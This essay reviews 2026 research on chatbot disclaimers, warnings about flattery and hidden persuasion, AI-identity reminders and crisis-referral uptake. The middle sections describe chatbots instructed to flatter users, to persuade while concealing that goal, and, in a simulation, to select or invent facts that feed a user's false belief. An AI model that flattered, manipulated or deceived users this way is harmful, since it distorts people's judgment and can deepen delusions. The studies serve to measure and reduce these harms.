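No experiment has tested how people respond to the same medical answers with the old disclaimer, with advice to see a doctor, and with neither. The nearest evidence suggests users have lost less protection than the fall in disclaimers from 26 percent to 1 percent of answers implies. General statements about an AI's limits have had little measurable effect on people's opinions or decisions, apart from the changes in reliance that Bo and colleagues found. The disclaimer that Bickmore and colleagues tested did affect people's plans, but it mentioned a doctor, as most answers in the second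 audit still do. It also concerned medication, where disclaimers were already rare. GPT-3.5 Turbo included one in only 0.3 percent of its answers on medication safety and drug interactions, compared with 81 percent of those on mental health.

Sharma and colleagues want a disclaimer in every medical answer, adapted to how serious the case is. Bickmore and colleagues recommend using disclaimers sparingly, when someone seems to be looking for medical advice to act on. The evidence on users supports adapting disclaimers to the case more than it supports putting one in every answer. Someone who takes a blood thinner and asks about ginseng needs to hear that a pharmacist should check the combination, and is more likely to notice this advice if the previous twenty answers didn't end with a similar disclaimer.

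## Warnings about flattery, persuasion and talking to a machine

A warning that a chatbot flatters people or is trying to persuade them is harder to act on than a disclaimer about errors. People can check an answer for errors somewhere else, but with flattery and persuasion, their own judgment may need correcting. The warning helps only if knowing about an influence weakens it. Two large experiments from the summer of 2026 had different results. Warnings did little to weaken flattery's influence, but disclosing that a chatbot was meant to persuade roughly halved its effect.

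### Banners above a flattering chatbot

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the earlier experiments, which involved 2,405 people. Flattery from a chatbot made people less willing to make up after a quarrel and made them trust the chatbot more.

Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether a warning banner could undo the effects of a chatbot's flattery. Participants talked with GPT-4o about disputes, such as ones over excluding somebody or getting involved in another person's business. The researchers had instructed the model to treat whatever participants had done as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable." The banner above the chat displayed either an identity disclosure ("This chatbot is AI, not human"), a warning about flattery, or that warning plus a sentence on flattery's harms.

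The table shows each banner's effect compared with no banner, in standard deviations (Cohen's d). A successful warning would make people less convinced that they were in the right and more willing to make amends.

| Outcome | "AI, not human" | Flattery warning | Flattery warning plus harms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moral trust in the chatbot | Under 0.08 either way | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | Under 0.08 either way | −0.11 | −0.11 |
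| How objective it seemed | Under 0.08 either way | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Quality of its replies | Under 0.08 either way | No significant change | −0.14 |
| Likelihood of using it again | Under 0.08 either way | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Feeling understood and cared for | Under 0.08 either way | No significant change | No significant change |
| Belief in being right | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Willingness to make amends | +0.03 | +0.06 | −0.01 |

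The identity disclosure had no measurable effect on anything. The two flattery warnings lowered people's opinion of the chatbot, though not by much.

People felt just as understood and cared for with a warning as without one. This fits the idea that flattery affects feelings that a warning doesn't change. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) links flattery's influence to these feelings in five preregistered studies with 3,075 people.

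The results for the last two rows are less clear than the paper's title suggests. Only two of the six comparisons clearly rule out an improvement of 0.15. These are the effects of the identity disclosure and the strongest warning on willingness to make amends. A third comparison is right at that threshold, and the other three are inconclusive. Five of the six estimates are also in the helpful direction.

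The experiment also had no group that talked to an unflattering chatbot, so it can't show how much of the flattery's effect a warning removed. Suppose flattery raised people's belief that they were right by 0.20. A warning that removed half of this effect would lower the belief by 0.10, which is close to what both flattery warnings did. The experiment was too small to distinguish that change from zero. It is unlikely to have missed a benefit of that size for making amends, because the interval for the strongest warning excludes an improvement of even 0.10.

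A warning could still protect people by reducing how often they use the chatbot. Those who saw a flattery warning said they were less likely to use it again for similar questions. If they asked a blunt friend instead, they would hear less flattery, even if they were no better at resisting it. But they were predicting their use of a chatbot they had just encountered in a survey, and they may not respond the same way to one they use every day.

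### Showing people the chatbot's instructions

Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied since August 2, 2026. It requires providers of chatbots to make sure users know they are interacting with an AI, but leaves the design of the notice open. In the last week of July, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested a prominent notice of this kind on 1,500 UK adults, alongside the disclosure of intent they would like added.

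Participants first rated their support for one of 60 policies on a scale from 0 to 100. They then exchanged two to six messages with a chatbot that argued for the policy, and rated their support again. The chatbot had instructions to persuade people with facts and evidence without revealing that goal. One group saw no notice. Another saw a card with the EU's "AI-generated" label before the chat and a banner during it. The third group's card also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method and the order to conceal its goal.

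Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points with no notice, 13.1 with the AI label and 6.3 with the label and the instructions. An equivalence test ruled out an effect of the AI label larger than 3.7 points in either direction.

The label was easy to see, and 98 percent of those who saw it remembered it afterward, but it gave almost none of them new information. At least 98 percent of participants in every group knew they had talked to an AI, and about 30 percent of those who saw no label falsely remembered one. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also cite earlier experiments with similar results. Gallegos and colleagues found that labeling written messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive, and Boissin and colleagues found that a conversation persuades people about equally well whether they think their partner is an AI or a human. An AI label could still be useful on a post or picture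 in a social media feed, where people often can't tell whether an AI made it.

Quoting the instructions lowered the chatbot's effect by 6.8 points compared with the AI label alone (95 percent interval 4.4 to 9.3, about a quarter of a standard deviation). People who saw the instructions were more aware that someone had tried to persuade them, and they reported arguing back more in their minds. They rated the chatbot as more manipulative and felt colder toward it, but they weren't significantly angrier. They wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no notice (3.4 against 3.0), so they didn't resist by leaving early.

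The estimated effect of the instructions was in the same direction for all 60 policies, but the statistical method makes such agreement more likely by pulling each policy's estimate toward the overall average. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also chose policies on which people had been fairly easy to persuade in an earlier experiment, so on other topics there may be less influence for a notice to remove.

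Some of the reduction might reflect pride, since a person who has just read that a chatbot is secretly trying to change their mind may not want to admit that it succeeded. The experiment measured opinions immediately after the chat, so it can't show whether the difference lasted.

The chatbot persuaded people less when they knew its instructions, but the experiment didn't test whether they became better at telling good arguments from bad ones. The chatbot argued with facts, and those people may have discounted good and bad arguments alike, as people sometimes do when they see a general disclaimer about errors.

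### Why one notice worked better

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr think the instructions worked because they told people something new. By the same reasoning, flattery warnings might fail because people already know that chatbots flatter, though they don't always notice it when it happens. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues found that 71 percent of their 24 participants did not notice that the chatbot helping them was sycophantic.

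People may know about flattery but not its consequences, a view found in the United Nations University article *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket*. The strongest banner was a partial test of this, because it said that flattery has harmed people's relationships and well-being. It did no better than the plain flattery warning.

It is also unclear what participants in the persuasion experiment learned from seeing the chatbot's instructions. The survey presented the conversation as outreach from "a campaign promoting this policy," so even participants who didn't see the instructions had a strong hint about which side the chatbot would take. Those who did see them may have been more surprised that the chatbot had been told to conceal its goal. If so, they may have reacted more to the attempted deception than to the persuasive purpose, and a notice from an honest campaign would have a smaller effect.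 The experiment can't separate these two reactions because everyone who saw any of the instructions saw all of them.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery is harder to discount because it concerns people's view of themselves. The persuasive chatbot made claims about public policy instead. This can't be the whole explanation either, because they also cite a 2026 study by Marvel and Ju in which warning labels did not reduce the overconfidence that flattering chatbots cause in political discussions.

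Experiments by Steve Rathje and colleagues suggest why a flattery warning might fail even in politics. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* reports that one-sided facts changed people's attitudes, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. People also tended to see the flattering chatbots as unbiased. A banner saying that a chatbot may "agree with and validate you" therefore warns people about the validation they enjoy, but not about the opposing facts the chatbot may leave out.

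I find the most convincing explanation is that the flattery banner was general and the persuasion notice was specific. The banner described what the chatbot "may" do. Someone in a quarrel can accept this and still conclude that the chatbot agrees with them this time because they are right. The persuasion notice quoted the instructions for the conversation readers were about to have, so they couldn't treat that conversation as an exception.

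*From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) argues that people need to experience AI failures, not just hear about them. It draws on inoculation theory, which the psychologist William McGuire developed in 1961. According to the theory, meeting a weak version of an argument helps people resist a stronger one later, much as a vaccine prepares the body for a disease. The paper cites research in which short videos about online manipulation made viewers better at identifying manipulative content, at a cost of about five cents a view. This is cheap and promising, but people who get better at identifying manipulation may not get better at resisting it.

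People who read the persuasive chatbot's instructions argued back more, but someone whose chatbot takes their side in a quarrel would have to argue against themselves. If this difference matters, the instructions should have helped less when people already supported the policy. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found no evidence that the instructions' effect depended on people's initial support, but their study may have been too small to detect a moderate difference. Agreeing with someone about a policy is also much less personal than telling them they treated a friend well.

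A single experiment could test most of these explanations. Half the participants would discuss a quarrel of their own, and the other half a political question. Within each half, some would talk to a chatbot that doesn't flatter them, and the rest to one that does. Those with the flattering chatbot would see either no notice, the general flattery banner, or the chatbot's actual instructions. Comparing the group that saw no notice with the group that wasn't flattered would show how much influence there is for a notice to remove.

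If specific notices work better, quoting the instructions should reduce flattery's influence on both politics and quarrels. If people's views of themselves are especially hard to protect, quoting the instructions should help with politics but not with quarrels. The researchers could also ask people beforehand how they think chatbots behave. If notices work by giving people new information, they should work best on the people they surprise. To test whether the attempt to deceive people has its own effect, the researchers could include an order to conceal the instructions in only some of the quoted versions.

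Changing a chatbot's manner may also affect people's opinions of it more clearly than its influence on them. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared a baseline chatbot with an objective version and two sycophantic ones. People rated the versions differently, but about as many changed their opinion with each. The direction of change did differ, which a count of changed opinions would have missed. Compared with the baseline, the objective version left people agreeing less with the statement they had discussed, by about 0.36 points. People also became more confident by 0.38 points on a five-point scale, with no significant difference between versions.

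It would also help to measure separately whether people notice the influence and whether they follow it. *AI Watchdog* (2026) does this to test a tool that alerts people to manipulation during a chat. It compares four versions of the tool against no intervention, and records whether people recognize a suspicious message and how often they choose the option the chatbot is steering them toward.

These measures can diverge because some people notice flattery and don't mind it. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) cites four studies in which some people became skeptical once they detected flattery, while others accepted or even welcomed it. One person described the chatbot as "manipulating you, just not in a bad way." A clearer warning would do little for someone who thinks this.

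### Why a perfect reasoner can still be misled

A warning may not protect even someone who responds to it perfectly. Chandra and colleagues show this with a mathematical model of delusional spiraling, in which a person becomes dangerously confident in a false belief over a long conversation with a chatbot. The simulated user is an ideal Bayesian, meaning she updates her beliefs exactly as the laws of probability require.

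In one of their examples, the user wonders whether vaccines are dangerous. In truth they are safe, but she starts out thinking that either is equally likely. Each round of the conversation has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion. The surer she is of a belief, the more often she states it.
2. The chatbot looks at two facts, such as news headlines. Each has a 60 percent chance of pointing toward the truth and a 40 percent chance of pointing away from it.
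3. The chatbot reports one fact. An impartial reply picks one at random and reports it truthfully. A sycophantic reply gives whatever best supports the opinion she just stated, even if the chatbot has to make it up.
4. The user updates her belief.

A number called π sets how often the chatbot gives a sycophantic reply, from never (0) to always (1).

A user who assumes the chatbot is impartial multiplies her odds that vaccines are dangerous by 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 each time she hears a fact suggesting danger. The first such fact raises her belief in the danger from 50 to 60 percent. She is then more likely to voice that belief in the next round, which gives a sycophantic chatbot another chance to support it. Once she has heard 12 more facts suggesting danger than facts suggesting safety, her odds are 1.5^12, or about 130 to 1, which means she is 99 percent confident. Chandra and colleagues call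 reaching this level a catastrophic spiral.

They simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of π. An impartial chatbot almost never led the unsuspecting user into a catastrophic spiral, while one that always flattered did so in half of the conversations. Even at π = 0.1, spirals were significantly more common than with the impartial chatbot.

Preventing the chatbot from making things up helps but doesn't solve the problem. If each true fact has a 40 percent chance of pointing the wrong way, a flattering chatbot choosing between two facts can support a false opinion in 64 percent of rounds (1 − 0.6 × 0.6). An impartial chatbot would report a misleading fact in only 40 percent. Batista and Griffiths (2026) make the related argument in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* that even a rational person can grow more certain without getting any closer to the truth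 when a source selects evidence to fit what that person already believes.

Chandra and colleagues then gave the user the equivalent of a perfect warning. She knew that the chatbot might flatter her and exactly how, but not how often. As the conversation went on, she estimated the frequency from its replies and discounted them accordingly. Catastrophic spirals became much rarer at every level of flattery. But when the chatbot flattered her in 10 to 50 percent of rounds, they were still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. Beyond about 60 percent, the risk fell because the flattery became obvious.

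A flattering chatbot that uses only true facts is more dangerous to this informed user than one that invents facts, probably because a careful selection of true facts looks more like honest reporting. So reducing a chatbot's false statements could make its remaining flattery harder to detect.

The model predicts that a good warning would help a great deal, though it is sometimes read as proof that warnings don't work. It shows the most that anyone could gain from knowing about flattery, and a one-line banner gives people far less information than the simulated user has. The model also leaves out everything she might learn elsewhere. A real person who doubts vaccines can ask a doctor or a sister, and the model doesn't estimate how much protection that provides.

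Two real cases suggest that suspecting a chatbot of flattery is often not enough to stop a delusion. Eugene Torres, an accountant, came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe, and Allan Brooks believed that he had made a major mathematical discovery. Chat transcripts show that both men eventually suspected their chatbots of flattering them, yet their delusions kept getting worse. Neither case shows whether a warning before the belief took hold would have helped.

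Flattery doesn't always entrench people's views, however. An abstract quoted by Human Progress describes an experiment in which 1,500 people made decisions in 30 settings from economics and the social sciences. The AI flattered them and mostly offered points supporting their initial leanings, but its advice still moved them away from those leanings on average. Most of the experts surveyed had predicted otherwise. In situations like these, a warning that made people dismiss the AI's advice could leave them more set in their views.

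### Reminders that the chatbot isn't human

Some laws require reminders that a chatbot isn't human. These reminders, like prompts to take a break, interrupt people who may be very attached to the chatbot, so both could affect feelings that a banner in a survey does not.

Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that reminders could hurt isolated users and lead people to confide more. They also raise a privacy concern, because what people confide in a chatbot lacks the legal protection it would have with a doctor or a lawyer.

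Their argument seems to contain a tension, because it isn't obvious why a reminder would hurt users who already know that they are talking to a machine. In Kokal's interview, Laestadius offers a way to reconcile the two claims by saying that people can know that a chatbot isn't human and still feel that it is "a bit sentient." A reminder might then hurt because it draws attention to something they know but prefer not to think about.

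The experiments on identity disclosures offer slight reassurance. The banner reading "This chatbot is AI, not human" didn't measurably change how understood or cared for people felt. In the persuasion experiment, the AI label changed warmth toward the chatbot by less than 5.2 points out of 100 in either direction. These results are evidence against the fear that a reminder takes away comfort, and about equally against the hope that it creates emotional distance.

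In other settings, an AI label can affect how people feel. Ibrahim and colleagues took their questions about feeling understood from research by Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), who found that messages from an AI could make people feel heard, but less so when a label identified the source. That may be because people could otherwise have thought a human wrote the message. Companion users, by contrast, already know they are talking to an AI.

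Neither 2026 experiment included people in a long relationship with a chatbot, and neither measured loneliness or suicidal thoughts. A banner that stays on the screen throughout a short chat is very different from a message that appears just after someone confesses to having no friends. The claims that reminders harm isolated users, or protect them from becoming too attached, are therefore untested.

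There is even less evidence on break prompts, and I know of no randomized experiment on whether they help or harm attached users. The closest is the experiment in which ChatGPT users were paid to go without AI services for a time, and on average became less lonely and spent more time with other people. This makes it less likely that a short break would harm a typical user, but the study probably left out the people most attached to their chatbots.

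In the spiraling model, a break would help the simulated user only if she came across other evidence during it. Her belief depends on the evidence she has heard, so if she stops at 90 percent confidence and hears nothing new before returning the next day, she is still at 90 percent. For someone who talks to nobody but the chatbot, a prompt to call a particular friend might therefore do more good than a prompt to rest.

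Chatbot companies could test both kinds of interruption more easily than outside researchers can. They could randomly vary the timing and wording of reminders, starting with users who show no signs of crisis, and stop if people in one group became more distressed. It would be useful to compare a reminder at the start of a session with the same reminder in the middle of an emotional conversation. Where the law requires reminders, companies could still vary their timing as far as the rules allow. Laestadius would like companies to work with researchers on their data and commit in advance to publishing the findings, whatever they are.

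## Whether crisis referrals lead people to help

Warnings and reminders ask people only to think differently about a chatbot. A crisis referral asks someone in distress to stop typing and contact another person, often a stranger. For the referral to help, five things have to happen:

1. The chatbot recognizes that the person may be in danger.
2. It offers a referral.
3. The person accepts the referral, meaning that they intend to use the help.
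4. The person makes contact with somebody who can help.
5. The person is better off as a result.

Uptake is the fourth step. Audits cover only the first two because a simulated user can't call anyone. Trials and surveys can measure the third and fourth, but they mostly rely on what people say they did. Studies usually don't measure the fifth.

How well a referral appears to work can depend on whether a study counts patients who sought care or patients who had a consultation. In a Peruvian study covered by the review *Interventions to increase help-seeking for mental health care*, 72 percent of 127 patients said they had sought specialist care after a health worker advised it, but only 55 percent had at least one consultation. The study concerned ordinary care, and the gap could be larger or smaller in crises.

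### Trials that followed people after the referral

The most informative trial took place in 2017, before today's chatbots existed. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention*, Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock (2019) studied Koko, an app where anonymous users help one another rethink stressful situations. Software checked each post for signs of a crisis, and human moderators decided the uncertain cases. Of 39,450 people who joined over six weeks, 1,580 wrote a post that Koko flagged.

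Koko showed all 1,580 participants a list of crisis services. The control group then continued using the app. The other group first had to say how likely they were to try the services. Those who answered "very likely" also continued using the app, while the rest of that group saw a menu of five common reasons for not using a crisis service. Tapping a reason brought up a few sentences about it. For example, someone who feared a visit from the police would read that this happens in fewer than 1 percent of cases.

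Five hours later, Koko asked people whether they had tried any of the resources. Only 41 percent answered, typically about 11 hours after seeing the list.

| People counted | Control group used a service | Barrier group used a service | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The 652 who answered the follow-up | 39.8% | 48.9% | 9.1 points |
| All 1,580, counting anyone who didn't answer as not having used one | 16.1% | 20.5% | 4.4 points |

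The trial's main result, a 23 percent increase in the use of crisis services, is a relative increase calculated from the first row (48.9 / 39.8 = 1.23). On the stricter count, Koko would have to offer the exercise to about 23 people for one more of them to report using a service. The exercise costs almost nothing to run, so even an effect this small would be worthwhile if it is real.

The main reason to doubt the result is that some people didn't answer. Although the two groups answered at nearly the same rate, the people who didn't answer could still have behaved differently from those who did. The benefit would disappear if, among nonrespondents, use of crisis services was about 7 percentage points higher in the control group than in the barrier group. There is no reason to expect this, but people whom Koko had classed as high risk were slightly less likely to answer, so the result is less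 certain for them.

It is also unclear what people meant when they said they had tried a resource, since the data don't identify the service for more than 40 percent of them. Crisis Text Line was the most commonly named service (18.5 percent of the barrier group and 14.4 percent of the control group), while only about 5 percent in each group named a suicide hotline.

Some people had told Koko that it had flagged them by mistake and that they weren't in crisis. Of those who answered the follow-up, 41 percent still said they had used a crisis service. Jaroszewski and colleagues suggest that some of these people were in crisis but had denied it, perhaps for the same reasons that keep people from seeking help. Alternatively, some people may have counted opening a link as trying the service, which would inflate the figures for both groups without necessarily creating a difference between them.

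The trial can't show which part of the exercise worked. The control group never had to say how likely they were to use the services, and answering that question may itself have prompted some people to act. Within the barrier group, neither the particular reasons people explored nor the number of reasons predicted whether they used a service, although the trial was too small to test this well.

*Improving Uptake of Mental Health Crisis Resources* (Cohen, Dobias and colleagues, 2023) reports a much larger difference in a later trial. Of the people who received an enhanced one-minute resource on social media, 78 percent reported using it, compared with 39 percent of those who received only a crisis hotline.

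But the two groups were reporting on different things. Using a one-minute resource on the screen is far easier than calling a hotline, and the follow-up came only ten minutes later. Dobias and colleagues describe Koko's self-help courses as lasting five to eight minutes, so if the enhanced version led people to one, they could have finished it by then without speaking to anybody. The 39 percent is also hard to take literally, because it is unlikely that so many people called a hotline within ten minutes when so few in the earlier trial named one after half a day. The trial is good evidence that people in distress will accept help that starts immediately in the same window, but much weaker evidence that they reached another person.

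Smaller studies have been less encouraging. *Recruitment of Participants and Delivery of Online Mental Health Resources* (2018) describes a pilot on the social network Tumblr. Four of the 11 people who received a list of resources and completed a survey had used at least one of them. One of the resources was a set of chat rooms.

*Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)* tested an adapted version of Koko's barrier exercise on 74 adults who had recently had suicidal thoughts. Participants answered several short surveys a day on their phones for two weeks. When someone reported more than minimal suicidal intent, the tool offered crisis services, asked what might stop the person from using them and responded to the answer. It did this 221 times, for 36 people. In surveys sent an hour after each use, nobody reported having contacted a service.

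If these people had behaved like Koko's control group, about a dozen would have reported using something. The shorter follow-up may explain part of the difference. Participants also often left before the end. They opened and submitted the tool 192 times but reached the question about barriers only 88 times.

The most likely explanation is that the exercise corrects false beliefs, but these participants' doubts came partly from experience. About a third had called a crisis line before, and on average they rated its helpfulness 1.1 out of 5. In the follow-up survey, the most common reasons for not using a service were that participants didn't think it would help (46 percent) and that they had handled things on their own (42 percent). It is easier to tell someone in a few sentences that the police rarely come than to persuade someone who found the last call useless that the next will be better.

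The ResourceBot study shows that the Koko result may not carry over to people who have already tried crisis services. But because it had no control group, we can't conclude that the exercise failed to increase uptake.

Those low ratings also bear on the fifth step. Research has found that crisis lines reduce callers' immediate risk, but those callers were already willing to call. People who call only because a chatbot persuaded them might benefit less, or they might benefit more if they have nobody else to talk to.

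So few referred people go on to use a service that a small increase in that share can matter more than referring everyone. Suppose a chatbot refers 88 of every 100 people in crisis, and they respond as Koko's users did on the stricter count. About 14 would use a service. If the chatbot referred all 100, about 16 would. If it referred only the original 88 but also gave them the barrier exercise, about 18 would.

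### Two audits that seem to contradict each other

Chatbots now offer a referral almost every time someone says plainly that they are suicidal. In the audit by Nepal and colleagues, chatbots gave a referral in their first reply in 99.7 percent of conversations, and nearly all of these first referrals named a specific resource. Older models named one less often. Sentio's *Original Research*, an audit of older models, found that Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT always encouraged people to seek help, but even DeepSeek, which named a specific resource most often, did so only 83 percent of the time.

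Another audit from October 2026 seems to show the opposite. Nix (2026) reported in TIME that chatbots are good at spotting distress but "frequently fail to refer users to resources" (*AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*). Such accounts draw on a figure of 35.3 percent from *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), a test developed at the company Scale AI.

Clinicians and crisis counselors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations and, for each one, a checklist of what a good reply should contain. Three AI models then scored the replies of 25 chatbots against these checklists. In 35.3 percent of the conversations in which a chatbot met every criterion for recognizing the crisis, it missed at least one item about resources. A chatbot could miss an item and still offer a referral. In a hypothetical case, a reply might give the 988 number but fail because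 the checklist also called for suggesting that the user ask a friend to stay the night.

Rein and colleagues examined 200 of these incomplete cases. Chatbots offered some route to human help in 94.5 percent of them, and named a crisis line or an emergency service in 77 percent. They offered no route in 5.5 percent. Applied to the whole set, that rate implies that chatbots recognized the crisis but offered no human help in about 2 percent of conversations, rather than 35 percent.

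That figure leaves out conversations in which the chatbot didn't fully recognize the crisis. By the published counts, chatbots missed at least one recognition criterion in about 32 percent of the conversations that had both kinds of criteria. Not all of these were serious failures, because the clinicians often disagreed about whether a reply must name the person's distress or can show understanding in other ways. But a chatbot that misses the distress is less likely to offer a referral, so the true rate of missing referrals is probably higher than 2 percent.

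Three differences in design explain most of the remaining contrast between the audits:

- Nepal and colleagues opened every conversation with an explicit statement about wanting to die. DistressBench also includes people who only hint at their distress.
- Nepal and colleagues counted any suggestion to contact another person, even a friend. DistressBench required the particular steps that a clinician had chosen for that situation.
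- DistressBench scored only the final reply, which in most conversations was the third. In 21 percent of the longer conversations among the 200 cases, the chatbot had mentioned human help earlier but left it out at the end.

Other audits suggest that chatbots have more trouble recognizing a crisis when the signs are less clear. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes tests by the company Mpathic in which chatbots generally handled explicit suicide risk better than ambiguous cases, and often missed signs of an eating disorder. Transluce found that newer models respond much better to obvious crises but still sometimes struggle when suicide comes up in fiction or roleplay.

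A model that misses a checklist item may have been able to include it. Rein and colleagues showed models their own incomplete reply beside one that met the criterion, without saying which was which, and asked which was better. The models mostly chose their own. Where the missing item concerned resources, 39 percent of their written explanations included an explicit defense of leaving it out. Clinicians and models may therefore be applying different standards, although an explanation written afterward doesn't show why the model originally left the item out.

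### What chatbots do after someone declines

Chatbots differ more once the user declines help. Nepal and colleagues define persistence as the number of user refusals, up to ten, after which a chatbot still recommended outside help. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.01 and Gemini 3.7 Flash averaged 9.94. Eight chatbots stopped recommending help after a single refusal at least half the time.

The table shows five of the chatbots. The middle three columns are percentages of the replies that followed a refusal.

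| Chatbot | Still referring after ten refusals | Urged outside help | Asked about safety | Asked about barriers | Referred again after a change of topic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99% | 99.9% | 2% | 2% | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66% | 95% | 97% | 2% | 89% |
| ChatGPT's default model | 0% | 43% | 98% | 1% | 34% |
| GLM 5.3 | 0% | 29% | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 3% | 100% | 0% | 76% |

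A chatbot can keep referring someone to help without checking on them. Gemini 3.7 Flash, for example, repeated its referral almost every time but rarely asked whether the person was safe. Claude Opus 5.5 always asked about safety but almost never mentioned outside help again until the subject changed. The 17 chatbots asked what was keeping the person from getting outside help in only 2 percent of the replies that urged it.

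The measure exaggerates how completely some chatbots stopped referring the user to help. After the first reply without a referral, the scripted user stopped declining help and soon changed the subject to medieval history. A chatbot that would have listened for one message and then repeated the referral would therefore score zero. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, referred the user again in 76 percent of conversations after the change of topic.

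How persistently chatbots offered referrals depended more on the chatbot than on the danger the user described. On average, they kept offering referrals through 4.3 refusals when users said they intended to act, and through 3.0 when users expressed only a passive wish to be dead. The difference was clearer after the change of topic, when chatbots returned to the referral in 68 percent of conversations about intent and 40 percent of those about passive thoughts.

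In all five product lines with an older and a newer version, the newer one persisted less. Persistence fell by about half in the two OpenAI lines and only slightly in the two Claude lines, where it was already near zero. Nepal and colleagues cannot say why. A company might have trained its models to repeat themselves less because users complained, or the change might be a side effect of something else.

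An audit cannot show whether the newer versions are worse for people in crisis, because that depends on what the repeated referrals achieved. The scripted user declined in the same words whatever the chatbot said, so even a well-chosen question about what was keeping them from seeking help could not have changed the outcome. Nepal and colleagues also tested the models directly rather than through the companies' apps, which may add safeguards. For example, Claude.ai might still show Anthropic's crisis banner after the model has stopped mentioning help.

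### How people in crisis receive a referral

For *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 53 US adults who had turned to an AI system during a mental health crisis, and interviewed 16 clinicians and advocates. None of the 53, including those whose chatbot had repeatedly recommended a helpline, reported contacting one afterward. One person became frustrated because "it mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline," and went to sleep without calling.

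About 60 percent of them still took some constructive step: 22 percent used a coping technique that the chatbot suggested, 20 percent sought professional care and 18 percent talked to a friend, relative or other peer. One person felt calm enough by morning to call their regular therapist. The measured uptake would be zero if a study counted only helpline calls and 38 percent if it counted any human help.

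Ajmani and colleagues conclude that referring people to a helpline does not lead them to use it. Their survey of 53 people is too small to support such a firm conclusion, and it doesn't establish how many of them received a referral. Only four described active suicidal thoughts. Most had turned to a chatbot about something like a bereavement, a quarrel or worsening depression, and may not have thought a crisis line was meant for them.

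The survey also doesn't show that the chatbots caused the constructive steps, since some respondents might have called a friend anyway. Respondents found the survey through the website and newsletter of the charity Mental Health America, and 79 percent were satisfied with the conversation they described. People who had the worst experiences may have been less likely to take part.

The survey is more useful for understanding why people choose a chatbot. A third feared that other people would judge them, and about a quarter didn't want to be a burden. For these people, following a referral means turning to another person, which is what they opened the chatbot to avoid. One respondent had fallen out with the only person they could normally turn to. Advising them to talk to someone they trust would not have helped much without some discussion of who else they had.

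Koko's users gave similar reasons. Among those who were unlikely to use the services, 53 percent said they just wanted to chat, 43 percent didn't want anyone to call the police, and 31 percent felt their thoughts were too intense to share. A text line can address the first reason by letting people chat. Participants in the ResourceBot study also chose text services over phone services by 81 to 19, so a chatbot that gives only a number to call is probably offering many people the option they like less.

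The wish to chat could be harder to overcome in a chatbot than it was on Koko, because a person who wants somebody to talk to at night can already get instant replies from the chatbot for as long as they like. Koko's exercise might therefore increase uptake less in ChatGPT or Claude, even if the original result is sound.

### Repeating the referral or staying with the person

The main argument for repeating a referral is that a first refusal poorly predicts what someone will do later. On Koko, among people who had said they were unlikely to use a service and who answered the follow-up, 43 percent reported that they had used one. This matters more because people with the worst symptoms tend to decline help, a pattern called help negation.

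A chatbot that stops referring may also take the place of the help it recommended. In the audit by Nepal and colleagues, the chatbots that dropped the referral sooner were much more likely to present themselves as the user's support (a correlation of −0.80 across the 17 chatbots). After one refusal, Claude Opus 5 replied, "I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere." This is kind, but it could make calling someone else seem less necessary. The correlation covers only what chatbots write, so it is unknown whether people respond this way.

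Those who want a model to keep talking with a person at risk worry more that the person will feel abandoned. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025) had 43 therapists and trainees play clients who revealed one risk factor after another to an open model, OLMo-2-32b. As the signs of risk added up, the model became less likely to invite the client to keep talking. Judd and colleagues argue that this could make people feel dismissed and discourage them from seeking help anywhere. They cite research showing that asking about suicide doesn't plant the idea and may reduce suicidal thoughts, and that treatments that address suicide directly tend to work better than those that avoid it.

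That study tested a single model, and withdrawal now seems less common. Most of the chatbots in the 2026 audit offered to continue the conversation in more than 80 percent of their replies after a refusal. The three exceptions also repeated the referral most, so a person who wanted to keep talking to them would mostly have received the same advice again.

A chatbot can repeat a referral and also keep talking with the person, and GPT-5.6 Luna usually did both. It is harder to decide what the chatbot should say next when someone has just declined help. Repeating the crisis number is quick and makes the advice hard to miss, but the person has already seen it. Asking what worries them might uncover a fear the chatbot can address, or it might feel like more pressure. Listening for a while may calm them, but by then they may no longer be willing to call.

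The experts Ajmani and colleagues interviewed mostly favored small steps toward another person. A chatbot could help someone list the people in their life who might be supportive, or rehearse how to start the conversation. This is a plausible compromise because it still aims for human contact but doesn't require it right away. It is also a better fit than a hotline number for people who fear being a burden.

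The existing trials support parts of this approach but don't settle the dispute. Koko's trial suggests that asking about barriers works better than only showing a list once, but no group in the trial saw the list repeatedly or received only sympathetic conversation. In the ResourceBot study, 28 of the 35 people who used the tool did so more than once, but none reported contacting a service afterward. This is some evidence against repeating referrals, at least with people who doubt that crisis lines help.

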